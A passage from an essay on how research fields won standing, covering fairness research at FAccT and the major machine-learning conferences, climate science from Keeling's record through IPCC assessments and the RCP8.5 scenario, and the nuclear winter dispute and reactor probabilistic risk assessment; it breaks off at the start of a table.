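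The workshop's organisers set out to study fairness in machine-learning models, and the mathematicians did as promised. But the broader fear was that institutions would use software to discriminate, and by that measure, studying the same few datasets again looks more like drift away from the original problem.

*Roles for Computing in Social Change*, a paper for the 2020 conference by Rediet Abebe, Solon Barocas and four colleagues, including Kleinberg and Raghavan, makes a good case that formal work can support social change without replacing other approaches. Researchers can measure a disparity that officials deny. They can make an agency state exactly what it wants to predict, which gives opponents something specific to attack. They can also show that no technical adjustment will solve a problem. The COMPAS theorem, for example, showed that no program could satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe,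 so people had to argue about which mistakes matter more. Benthall concedes that the mathematicians exposed fairness as "an inherently political question".

That argument is a better defence of the theorem than of all the work that followed. A result about the limits of formulas needs proving only once, but many later papers proposed another measure or another correction. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a review of 692 papers on AI bias, classified 46 per cent of them as general fairness and bias mitigation, meaning methods and frameworks not tied to any particular use. Papers on health care made up about 17 per cent.

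Some of the critics had helped run the conference. Sorelle Friedler, who co-wrote the Selbst paper, had co-chaired the 2018 programme committee, and her co-author Suresh Venkatasubramanian had handled that year's press enquiries. Laufer and colleagues also mapped citations between papers and found that the Selbst paper was the most cited in the cluster on social science, ethics and accountability. They found that legal, ethical and social-science work had increased between 2018 and 2021. Such criticism might have taken longer to find a place at machine learning's own conferences, though this cannot be tested.

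### The case for each venue

The conference's leaders explained in a strategic plan, FAccT (2019), why they wanted a dedicated venue. It was to be a "home" for computer scientists and equally for people from the other disciplines the subject needed. They described a "big tent" that would include proofs, interview studies and legal analyses, provided the work engaged seriously with the social side of a problem. They excluded "purely hypothetical" problems and wanted papers to address problems that were realistic in the near term, which would have ruled out much early work on AI safety.

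Controlling the review process also let them adapt it to other disciplines. Law and humanities scholars often need to publish in journals, so FAccT lets authors present a paper without putting it in the proceedings. It accepts Word documents as well as the LaTeX files that computer scientists prefer. In 2026 the chairs introduced a "revise and resubmit" decision like those journals use. It went to 304 papers, and reviewers eventually accepted 216 of them, which made up two thirds of that year's programme.

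The main argument for integration is that people who build AI systems go to NeurIPS and ICML. A fairness researcher who publishes there has to persuade sceptical engineers, and an engineer may come across the work without looking for it. The founders recognised the danger of isolation, and one of the plan's eight goals is to "avoid being an island". When Laufer and colleagues surveyed people connected with the conference, one worried that it isolated those with ethical concerns from the main body of technical researchers. Others said that associating with it could be risky for a junior researcher.

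A shared venue also does not guarantee shared standards. Survey respondents gave FAccT an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to other disciplines, but only 3.11 for how mixing disciplines affected the quality of reviewing. Some described open disdain for engineers, while others thought the conference had too many small technical improvements to systems that perhaps should not exist. Only 60 of the 918 people invited replied, so the survey is better evidence that these complaints existed than of how common they were. The 2025 chairs still had to write guides explaining the review process, which is typical of computer science but less familiar to scholars from other disciplines.

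### What the counts show

The general machine learning conferences publish many fairness papers, which suggests that having a separate conference has not cut fairness off from machine learning. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) used keywords to count papers on fairness and bias at six conferences. The total rose from 57 in 2019 to 408 in 2024, when NeurIPS and FAccT each accepted 83 and ICML accepted 44. By 2025 the total had reached 462, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

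An earlier count gave a similar result. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) identified 558 fairness articles from 2014 to June 2021 by searching the titles of papers at FAccT and its predecessor workshops, at AIES (a conference on AI and ethics), and at five large machine-learning and data-mining conferences. FAccT had published only 224 papers on all subjects by then, so at least 334 must have come from elsewhere.

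Fairness researchers could therefore use both venues, sending a theorem to NeurIPS and an interview study to FAccT, and the citation map suggests that they roughly did so. The most-cited paper in the map's cluster on fairness and machine learning, by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, appeared at NeurIPS in 2016. Buolamwini and Gebru's face-analysis study, the most cited in the cluster on bias in computer vision, appeared at the 2018 fairness conference. Companies changed their products because of that study, which weakens the assumption that developers notice only work from their own conferences.

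FAccT's recent programmes fit this division of labour. In 2026, 115 accepted papers listed evaluation as their main focus and another 78 listed people's experiences of AI. Forty listed "power and practice", compared with 32 for developing and deploying systems. These labels differ from Laufer and colleagues' categories, so they can't show exactly how far the conference has moved, but building fairer systems is clearly no longer its main activity.

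The subject's share of papers at the general conferences, however, has not grown. Stanford HAI groups fairness with privacy, transparency and security as "responsible AI", and in 2025 such papers made up about 8 per cent of the programme at NeurIPS and ICML, compared with 67 per cent at FAccT. Stanford HAI describes the share at the general conferences as flat since 2019, although between 2023 and 2024 it fell from 13.8 to 9 per cent at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4 to 8.2 per cent at ICML. Fairness papers at these conferences have multiplied largely because the conferences have grown.

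The series begins a year after the separate conference did, so it can't show whether FAccT drew papers away from NeurIPS. Keywords are also a poor way to identify the work a dedicated venue was meant to protect. A third of FAccT's papers in 2025 matched none of the terms for responsible AI, and a sociologist's paper about welfare officials could easily be one of them.

The conference opened to more disciplines, but its studies of people still drew mostly on Western countries. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined the 128 papers from 2018 to 2022 that had human participants, or data about people, from identifiable countries. In 84 per cent of these papers, all the people came from Western countries, and in 63 per cent, all came from the United States. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) compares the 84 per cent with 76 per cent for CHI, a conference on how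 people use computers, and 37 per cent for ICWSM, a conference on social media.

Part of the reason is that researchers habitually reused a few public American datasets, including COMPAS. Septiandri and colleagues found that only researchers who ran their own interviews or surveys added much variety, but they could not attribute the gap between FAccT and CHI to the choice of datasets. Their study shows that a dedicated conference can be parochial, but it does not show whether machine learning as a whole is any better, because it does not compare FAccT with NeurIPS.

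In the summer of 2025 Dudy and colleagues asked FAccT's members to vote on short statements about the conference, many of them written by participants. The 128 people who took part broadly agreed that the conference leaned towards the United States and the West, and a majority thought it handled exchanges between disciplines respectfully. They were divided over how much it should do to produce practical results. As in the earlier survey, people chose whether to take part, and those who did made up about 6.5 per cent of the members of the conference's main online forum.

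Publishing alongside the people who build AI has not ensured that companies report on fairness. Stanford HAI found that almost all developers of leading models publish their scores on standard tests of ability, but few publish scores for fairness, security or truthfulness. Only one of the models it compared, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had published results on more than two of the responsible-AI tests it tracked. Companies also run private tests, so a missing score doesn't prove that a model wasn't tested. Stanford HAI explains the gap partly by noting that a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for a medical one. Selbst and his colleagues made a similar argument in 2019.

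## Climate science: standing through measurement and agreed assessments

People who worried about carbon dioxide had to wait for the atmosphere to change, whereas fairness researchers could prove theorems about public data within a few years of their first workshop. When Callendar made his claim in 1938, he relied on scattered, inconsistent measurements of carbon dioxide, and many experts expected the oceans to absorb most of what industry emitted. Governments agreed to let scientists report to them regularly on the subject only after another fifty years of measurement and expert review.

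### Keeling's record

In March 1958 Charles David Keeling, a chemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, began recording carbon dioxide high on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano far from factories and forests. Earlier readings had varied widely from place to place, partly because nearby chimneys and plants affected the samples. Keeling used a more precise instrument, which measured how much infrared light the air absorbed, and checked it against gases of known composition. His first readings were around 315 parts per million (ppm). The level rose until May, then fell until autumn as northern plants took up carbon to grow. The next year it followed the same cycle at a slightly higher level. In 1960 Keeling reported that the gas was accumulating. The level is now above 420 ppm.

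A sceptic could accept this record without accepting any theory of climate, so it was a good starting point for persuading other scientists. But budget cuts stopped the Mauna Loa measurements for about three months in 1964, and Keeling recalled in a 1998 memoir that officials came to regard his work as routine monitoring, which a research agency had little reason to support. Such measurements are far more useful after twenty years than after two, so Keeling needed sponsors who would pay for many years before they saw much result.

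### The Charney report

The record showed that carbon dioxide was rising but not how much warming to expect. In 1979 President Carter's science adviser asked the US National Academy of Sciences, which gave the question to a panel of nine under Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT who had helped make the first computer weather forecasts. The panel met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. It compared climate models from two groups, led by Syukuro Manabe in Princeton and James Hansen at NASA. The models' estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ran from about 2°C to just under 4°C. The panel also looked for any overlooked physical effect that might make the warming negligible, and found none. Its own estimate was 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

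Scientists call this number the equilibrium climate sensitivity, *S*. It is the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide once the oceans have caught up, which takes centuries. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount, so if the concentration rises from its pre-industrial 280 ppm to *C*, the eventual warming is about

Δ*T* = *S* × log₂(*C*/280)

The latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still puts *S* at about 3°C, the panel's central estimate, with a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

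Charney's name gave the panel credibility, as Frickel and Gross's account would suggest. He was among the most respected meteorologists alive, and most of his panel had not built their careers on carbon dioxide, so other scientists could not easily call them partisans. The panel's range was wide enough to reflect its uncertainty, which also helped, because later results could vary within it without discrediting the panel.

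### How governments approve a summary

A national academy could advise only its own government with much authority. In 1988, the year a drought and Hansen's testimony to the Senate made warming front-page news in America, two United Nations bodies founded the IPCC. It has 195 member states, and by the IPCC's own description its authors are volunteers who assess thousands of published papers. It does no research of its own. Each of its three working groups produces a long report and a short Summary for Policymakers, by these steps:

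1. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and the member governments agree on it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments have elected, chooses among them.
3. The authors write a first draft of the chapters, and any expert can register to comment on it.
4. The authors write a second draft and a first version of the summary. Experts and governments comment on both. The authors have to answer every comment, and separate review editors check that they have.
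5. Governments comment on the final draft of the summary.
6. Delegates and authors meet, usually for about a week, and go through the summary line by line. The delegates look for wording that no government opposes. The authors can reject wording that contradicts their chapters.

The governments then accept the long report as a whole, without editing it. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

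A 1995 meeting in Madrid produced the best-known sentence from this process: "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." Delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought it, and the meeting considered several stronger adjectives before settling on "discernible". Once oil exporters had agreed to the sentence, nobody could plausibly call it the opinion of a few activists. Critics in the United States instead attacked the procedure, accusing Ben Santer, a lead author, of improperly altering his chapter after the meeting. The IPCC replied that its rules had required him to revise it in response to comments.

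Diplomats also find an approved summary hard to dispute, because their own governments agreed to it. Geden (2025) observes that negotiators at the UN climate talks, where countries also decide by consensus, usually do not question the view agreed between authors and governments.

A drawback of requiring governments' agreement is that they can remove material. In Berlin in 2014, they deleted several figures from a summary because the figures grouped countries' emissions by income, which might have affected who had to pay for emissions cuts. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

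### Do climate scientists understate the danger?

A process that rewards agreement might also reward caution. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Sceptics had accused the field of alarmism for twenty years, so Brysse and colleagues checked earlier projections against observations. Global temperature had stayed within the projected range. But satellites showed the sea rising by more than 3 millimetres a year, compared with the roughly 2 implied by the IPCC's 2001 report, and Arctic summer ice had shrunk faster than nearly all models predicted.

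Brysse and colleagues also studied two cases in detail. One was the West Antarctic ice sheet, which some glaciologists had thought since the 1970s might collapse. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but this left out any rapid acceleration in ice flow, because nobody could yet model it reliably. The other was Arctic ozone. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a severe ozone hole might open over the north. The weather warmed, no hole appeared, and critics accused the agency of raising a false alarm. Brysse and colleagues attribute scientists' caution partly to norms they admire, such as restraint, dispassion and moderation, which lead them to want stronger evidence for an alarming result than for a dull one.

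RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, instead attributed the examples, including the ice sheets and the ozone warning, to a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. On this reading, the IPCC left out fast-moving ice because it had no number for it, and would also have left out good news it couldn't quantify. That is a fair point about motives, but a coastal planner who took the 59 centimetres as an upper limit was misled either way. The bigger weakness is that Brysse and colleagues did not sample predictions at random. They acknowledge that scientists have sometimes over-predicted and say that this happens less often, but a handful of cases can't establish how much less.

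A much larger count, in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026), points the other way. The study used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from all six IPCC assessments and ten American and British news outlets. The Summaries for Policymakers leaned towards the severe end of the evidence presented in the longer technical summaries, and the news outlets leaned further, though the claims stayed within the IPCC's accepted ranges. The shift into the Summaries for Policymakers was small. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, puts it at 4 to 13 per cent of the largest possible shift, or at most about a quarter of a point on the study's scale from −2 to +2.

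This finding doesn't refute the idea of least drama, though Pielke, a long-standing critic of the IPCC, thinks it does so "comprehensively". The two studies make different comparisons. Brysse and colleagues compared projections with what later happened, whereas Galiani and colleagues compared one IPCC text with another. If the experts' range for sea level is too low, a summary that emphasizes the top of that range can still understate the rise. The new study does count against the common suspicion that line-by-line approval weakens the scientific message. On average, the summaries come out slightly stronger, even though oil exporters take part in approving them.

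### Counting degrees

Excessive caution can also show in which futures researchers study. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) counted mentions of temperatures in degrees Celsius in IPCC reports published between 2013 and 2019, and compared how often each appeared with how likely that much warming would be at a given concentration of carbon dioxide. At 700 ppm, which many scenarios without new climate policy pass by 2100, there is about a two-thirds chance of warming of 3°C or more, but such temperatures made up just over 10 per cent of mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a 10 per cent chance but made up under 1 per cent of mentions. More than half the mentions were of 1.5°C.

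Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that their method is crude. The IPCC's 2014 report on impacts mentions 8°C only three times, and one of those mentions refers to local warming in the Arctic and another to the temperature that suits salmon. The result also depends on the concentration. At 550 ppm, the level they expected to result from governments' stated policies, the pattern of mentions roughly overlaps with the probabilities if they leave out a special report on 1.5°C, which governments had requested at the 2015 Paris climate conference.

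The follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, is more persuasive because it compares the IPCC with its own past. In 2022 they repeated the search on all the IPCC's reports since its first assessment and found about 11,000 temperature mentions. The first four assessments gave roughly equal space to warming above and below 2°C. The fifth leaned towards 2°C, and in the sixth only 14 per cent of mentions were above it. The special report accounts for little of this change, because leaving it out lowers the share for 1.5°C only from 49 to 45 per cent. Emissions had not fallen enough to justify the change either, as existing policies were still expected to lead to warming of between 2.5 and 2.9°C by 2100. Jehn and colleagues think the most likely cause is the Paris Agreement, which made 1.5 and 2°C the official goals. Warin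 and Bisson (2026), in *AI-assisted longitudinal comparison of scenario knowledge representation in IPCC synthesis reports*, describe a similar shift from scenarios that only depict future climates towards scenarios tied to policy.

Luke Kemp, who worked on the second count, led a group of eleven researchers who proposed a remedy in *Climate Endgame* (2022). They asked scientists to study whether climate change could cause mass extinctions or mass deaths, how it might set off wars or financial crises, and how these dangers could add to one another. They also wanted an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. Their case rests on ordinary risk management, in which a small chance of a very large loss can matter more than the most likely outcome. As an illustration, they estimated that by 2070 about two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C,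 compared with about 30 million today. Critics soon objected to the estimate's assumption of high emissions and rapid population growth.

### The very high emissions scenario

Climate modellers all run the same few emissions scenarios so that they can compare results. From 2011 the highest was RCP8.5, in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. The 8.5 is the extra heating in watts per square metre. In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked researchers to stop treating this worst case as the most likely one. In the Inside Climate News article *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, Hausfather said that RCP8.5's designers had meant to explore an "unlikely high-risk future". Scientists and energy experts simplified it to "business as usual", and the media spread the mistake.

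Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, explain that RCP8.5 came from around the 90th percentile of the projections then available for a world without climate policy. The energy modellers who wrote the scenario knew this, but many of the climate scientists who used it did not, because the two groups communicated badly. The scenario was also convenient for research, since strong climate forcing produces effects that stand out from natural variation. Old assumptions also stayed in use because scenarios took years to produce. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, note that the last set took from 2015 to 2020 to pass from energy models through climate models, so some of the projected years were over before anyone could study the impacts.

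Their paper sets out the replacement scenarios. It calls emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions trends. The previous best case is also gone, because every new scenario passes 1.5°C of warming at least for a time. In *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026), Van Vuuren says the world is in a much worse position than it was fifteen years ago.

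These findings seem to contradict the temperature counts. A reader who commented on *Betting on the best case* argued that if Jehn had searched for "RCP8.5" instead of degrees, he would have found that nearly all impact studies compare that scenario with a very low one. RCP8.5 implies more than 4°C of warming, so by this measure researchers had studied high warming too much.

### Why both complaints can be right

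An emissions scenario is an assumption about what people will burn. The resulting temperature also depends on the climate sensitivity, *S*, and on how much carbon dioxide the oceans and plants absorb. By the formula above, 700 ppm would eventually cause about 2.6°C of warming if *S* is 2°C and about 6.6°C if *S* is 5°C. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through one simple climate model many times, varying these properties within the ranges the evidence supports.

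| Scenario | Net CO₂ emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | 126 | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High (new): governments roll back climate policy | 55 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Medium (new): policies stay as in 2025 | 34 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| Low (new): governments strengthen policy rapidly | −9 | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |

The new high scenario has less than half the old one's emissions in 2100, but its range still includes 4°C of warming. Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4°C by 2150 at one in four even under today's policies. Hausfather and Peters' view that RCP8.5 is a poor forecast is therefore compatible with Jehn and Kemp's view that researchers should find out what 4°C would be like.

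Whether researchers already know what high warming would do is harder to settle. They have modelled crops, coral reefs and fisheries under RCP8.5 many times, and those studies remain evidence about a world 4°C warmer, though they put it too early and make it look too likely. Researchers have done much less work on how such changes would combine to affect whole economies and societies. Jehn and colleagues point out that the IPCC called estimates of total impacts above 3°C rare, and Kemp's group was asking mainly for research of that kind. In the discussion of the second count, Jehn placed the main gap between 2 and 3.5°C, which is where current policies lead. Researchers had focused on warming below that range because of official targets, and on warming above it because RCP8.5 was a convenient scenario.

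This looks like a mild case of problem drift from two directions. Governments needed to know what harm they would avoid by limiting warming to 1.5°C, and planners need a worst case. Researchers went wrong when they relied on the available targets and scenarios instead of judging which futures were likely or dangerous.

Opponents made use of the correction. In May 2026 President Trump wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. On 2 December Yandell (2026) reported in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’* that Trump had gone further after failed climate talks, saying that a UN group had withdrawn its earlier science. The group had withdrawn nothing, and scientists outside the IPCC had written the new scenarios. Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for diplomats to deny a finding to one another, but it does little to restrain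 a president addressing voters.

### Did putting science first delay action?

The historian Joshua Howe argues more broadly in *Behind the Curve* (2014) that the strategy that won climate science its standing also held back political action. In his account, scientists and their environmentalist allies put science first because they assumed governments would act once the knowledge was good enough. The political dispute then centered on the science. Opponents of regulation could ask for more certainty instead of defending coal or oil, and scientists find it hard to refuse a call for more research. Meanwhile, advocates neglected moral and economic arguments that did not depend on new findings.

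The years after the Charney report fit this account. Its foreword warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". Four years later, another panel of the same academy accepted much of the same physics but recommended more research and no immediate change in fossil fuel use. Atmospheric carbon dioxide rose from about 315 ppm when Keeling started measuring it to about 400 ppm when Howe published, while the evidence improved almost every year.

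Howe can't show what a different strategy would have achieved. Fossil fuel companies would have resisted a moral campaign too, and its leaders would have had no Charney report to cite in 1979. Reliance on science also can't be the main reason the United States did much less than Germany to pay for solar panels early, because politicians in both countries were reading the same IPCC summaries in the 1990s and 2000s. Hausfather and colleagues credit German and Japanese subsidies in those decades with helping to make solar power cheap, and they estimate that policy and technology together have cut expected warming in 2100 by about 0.7°C. Howe's argument better explains why American advocates had so little else ready when their opponents began to attack the science.

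## Nuclear risk: the nuclear winter dispute and reactor accident analysis

Climate scientists mostly let official panels tell the public about carbon dioxide, but Carl Sagan, a Cornell astronomer with a popular television series, warned the public about nuclear winter himself. In October 1983 he wrote in a Sunday magazine that a nuclear war could bring months of freezing darkness, almost two months before a scientific journal published his group's calculations. Reactor safety engineers started from inside the government. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, paid for the first full estimate of the likelihood of a severe accident, hoping it would reassure people. Critics attacked both efforts. Regulators now use the engineers' method routinely, while scientists still disagree about how far a nuclear war would cool the climate.

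### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city can start fires kilometres away. Burning buildings, plastics and oil give off smoke containing soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain usually clears smoke from the lower atmosphere within weeks. But an intense fire can drive smoke into the stratosphere or close to it, where sunlight heats the soot and makes it rise further. It can stay above the rain clouds for years and spread around the world. The land below gets less sunlight and cools, less water evaporates, and less rain falls. Harvests then fail, even in countries that took no part in the war.

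The mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere, *M*, is roughly the product of five quantities:

*M* = *A* × *F* × *b* × *e* × *s*

*A* is the area that burns, *F* the fuel per square metre, *b* the fraction of the fuel that burns, *e* the soot per kilogram burned, and *s* the fraction of the soot that gets high enough. Because these quantities are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If each could be half or double its best estimate, the total could be as little as 1/32 of the best estimate or as much as 32 times it. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, reviewed the main studies up to 2020 and found that the height at which smoke enters the atmosphere was among the assumptions that varied most.

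Two chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, drew attention in 1982 to the smoke from fires that a nuclear war would start. Carl Sagan had come to the subject by studying Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft reached the planet in 1971, a dust storm covered it, and the spacecraft's instruments showed that the dust warmed the upper air and cooled the ground. Sagan and two NASA colleagues then calculated how much volcanic dust should cool the Earth. Their results, usually a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements.

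In *Nuclear winter* (1983), Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan applied the method to war. The paper is usually known as TTAPS, from their initials. They modelled several dozen wars, including a main case in which the two sides exploded 5,000 megatons, equal to five billion tons of TNT. According to the abstract, wars of several thousand megatons could cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, if the bombs fell on cities, could cause months of frost in a northern summer. But the model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to carry warmth inland from the oceans. Critics also thought it handled rain poorly, which would remove some of the smoke.

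### A Sunday magazine before *Science*

Sagan's *Nuclear Winter* appeared in *Parade* on 30 October 1983 and reached 10 million Americans, according to NTI's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation*. The TTAPS paper came out in *Science* on 23 December. Between the two publications, the scientists held a public conference in Washington. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account, quotes a publicist who thought the conference benefited from the American invasion of Grenada, because the army had restricted coverage there and reporters came home needing something else to write about.

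Sagan also drew conclusions about policy before his readers could check the science. In the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs*, he cited the TTAPS paper as "in press" while arguing that nuclear arsenals should be cut to a small percentage of their existing size (Sagan, 1983). He put the threshold for a nuclear winter at 500 to 2,000 warheads.

Sagan had considered the case for restraint. He wrote in *Parade* that scientific conservatism "generally works well" but is more doubtful when billions of lives are at stake. He was rejecting a habit that Brysse and colleagues later found among climate scientists. He told readers that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the results, and he admitted that the effects might prove milder. Still, the *Parade* article gave −25°C as the result of the main case and called human extinction "a real possibility", while the journal abstract called the results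 "necessarily imprecise".

Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that some scientists resented Carl Sagan for using his fame for advocacy. Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the hydrogen bomb, called him a "propagandizer". *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, quotes two academics with less stake in weapons research. George Rathjens of MIT thought nuclear winter was the worst misrepresentation of science to the public he could remember, and the climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity".

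### Did the publicity damage the science?

Official reviewers were more sympathetic to the idea. Early in 1983, months before the *Parade* article, the Pentagon had asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the atmospheric effects of nuclear war. The committee that wrote the National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985) included Turco, Toon and Birks, but also two retired vice admirals and a scientist from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. The committee could not offer a simple finding because much of the basic information did not exist.

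Turco (1986), in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, reports that this review and two others, one Canadian and one international, all considered nuclear winter "a clear possibility". Turco was not a neutral source, but the international study involved 300 scientists from more than 30 countries, and Malone argued in *Nuclear Winter*, a letter to *The Scientist*, that it had settled the scientific question.

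The predictions became milder. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) used a three-dimensional model in which winds brought heat from the oceans. It predicted a shorter, less severe chill, which people soon called "nuclear autumn". They considered human extinction very unlikely but still thought failed harvests could kill great numbers of people far from the war. That November, Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in *The Wall Street Journal*. Turco maintained that the new models' temperature drops were very similar to the old ones if one allowed for the oceans and the season. By 1990, however, he and his four co-authors had lowered their own estimates, according to *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (Browne, 1990).

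The fullest history is *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009) by the historian Lawrence Badash, who interviewed several of the main participants and found internal memos and obscure technical reports. His former student Hamblin (2012), in *The Long Cold Nuclear Winter*, finds the book split between scientific objectivity and moral conviction, so it may be somewhat sympathetic to the scientists. Badash writes that Sagan turned to the public because the Reagan administration was hostile to the arms cuts his finding seemed to require.

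The record doesn't support the claim that publicity wrecked nuclear winter research, at least at first. Scouras and colleagues count eleven comprehensive studies in about eight years, by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Australia. The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation helped pay for them. Congress held hearings, required the Pentagon to report on the subject twice, and told the government to discuss joint studies with the Soviet Union.

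The publicity changed few minds about weapons. Sagan saw nuclear winter as a reason for deep cuts, Reagan saw it as a reason for missile defence, and the Pentagon saw it as one more reason to deter war. The Soviet government used it against the American idea of a limited nuclear war. Badash also describes critics who dismissed it as one more horror on a list that was already long enough.

Publications then declined. Scouras and colleagues attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War and, to a lesser extent, to the mixing of science and politics. But by their count, publications had already dropped to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The end of the Cold War explains the near absence of papers from 1994 to 2006 better than it explains the first drop. Damaged credibility, the completion of the big reviews and improved relations between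 Washington and Moscow might each explain some of that drop, but a count of papers can't separate these causes.

### The revival and its unresolved step

In 2007 Toon and Alan Robock, both veterans of the 1980s research, and their colleagues published studies of a war between India and Pakistan. They estimated that explosions totalling little more than a megaton on cities would cool the world by about 1.25°C for several years and reduce rainfall by 10 per cent. They also repeated the superpower case with a modern climate model, far better than the one used in 1983. Assuming the same kind of smoke, they still found catastrophic cooling of 7 to 8°C that lasted for years.

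The weak point in these studies is their estimate of how much smoke would rise high into the atmosphere. In 2018 a Los Alamos group used the same India–Pakistan war and the same climate model as one of the studies, but also simulated the fires. Less smoke rose high in its simulation, and the group found no nuclear winter. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the simulated fire was not typical of one in a crowded South Asian city, where there would be more to burn and the fire might become a firestorm. Scientists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, then found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, though a shorter one than Robock and Toon's group expected.

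Ross (2025) argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists have divided by employer, with university researchers predicting severe cooling and weapons laboratories playing it down. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in new weapons affects how they judge uncertainty. The Livermore result fits this pattern poorly, and the university researchers have commitments too, since their papers often end by calling for disarmament. In recent years, foundations and disarmament groups have also partly funded their work.

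Congress asked for a new review in 2021. The resulting National Academies report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), proposed four war scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their emissions, and in how people would respond. It recommended that many groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate modellers do. Ross reports that the studies the report reviewed largely agreed that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the globe, but disagreed about whether the soot would get there.

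*A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) describes modelling in which such a war does as much damage to the ozone layer as a larger one between the United States and Russia. In the announcement of a lecture for CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Toon says environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, but calls the environmental part difficult to predict.

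The UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up an independent panel on the effects of nuclear war. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists 21 experts and a report due in 2027, which will be the first UN study of this kind since 1988. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's work as still under way in November. Four decades after the *Parade* article, nuclear winter is getting the kind of international assessment that climate scientists obtained much earlier.

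### A number for reactor accidents

Reactor engineers, by contrast, had a sponsor, the AEC, that badly wanted them to calculate the odds of a major accident. In 1957 a study for the AEC estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people, and an unpublished update in the 1960s raised the figure to perhaps 45,000. The AEC insisted that such an accident was extremely unlikely but could not show it. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes two early attempts to calculate the odds. The first could not rule out a major accident every 500 years of reactor operation, which would mean two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The second was far more optimistic, implying that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had only one.

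Probabilistic risk assessment replaces such guesses with a calculation from the failure rates of a plant's parts. Analysts start with a fault, such as a leaking pipe, and follow what happens if each safety system works or fails. For each system they draw a fault tree, a diagram that works back from the system's failure to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. Bell Labs developed fault trees for the American missile programme in 1962.

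Suppose a leak happens once every 100 years, and either of two pumps can then cool the reactor. Each pump fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Multiplying this by the yearly chance of a leak gives one accident in a million years, the same figure American regulators had long assumed.

Now suppose both pumps start through relays of the same make, and a manufacturing defect stops all of them one time in 1,000. The tree needs an OR gate at the top, because cooling fails if the relays are defective or if both pumps fail on their own. With *c* for the chance of the shared defect, *p* for the chance that one pump fails and *n* for the number of pumps,

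P(no cooling) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *pⁿ*

| Pumps | Chance of no cooling if failures are independent | Chance with the shared defect |
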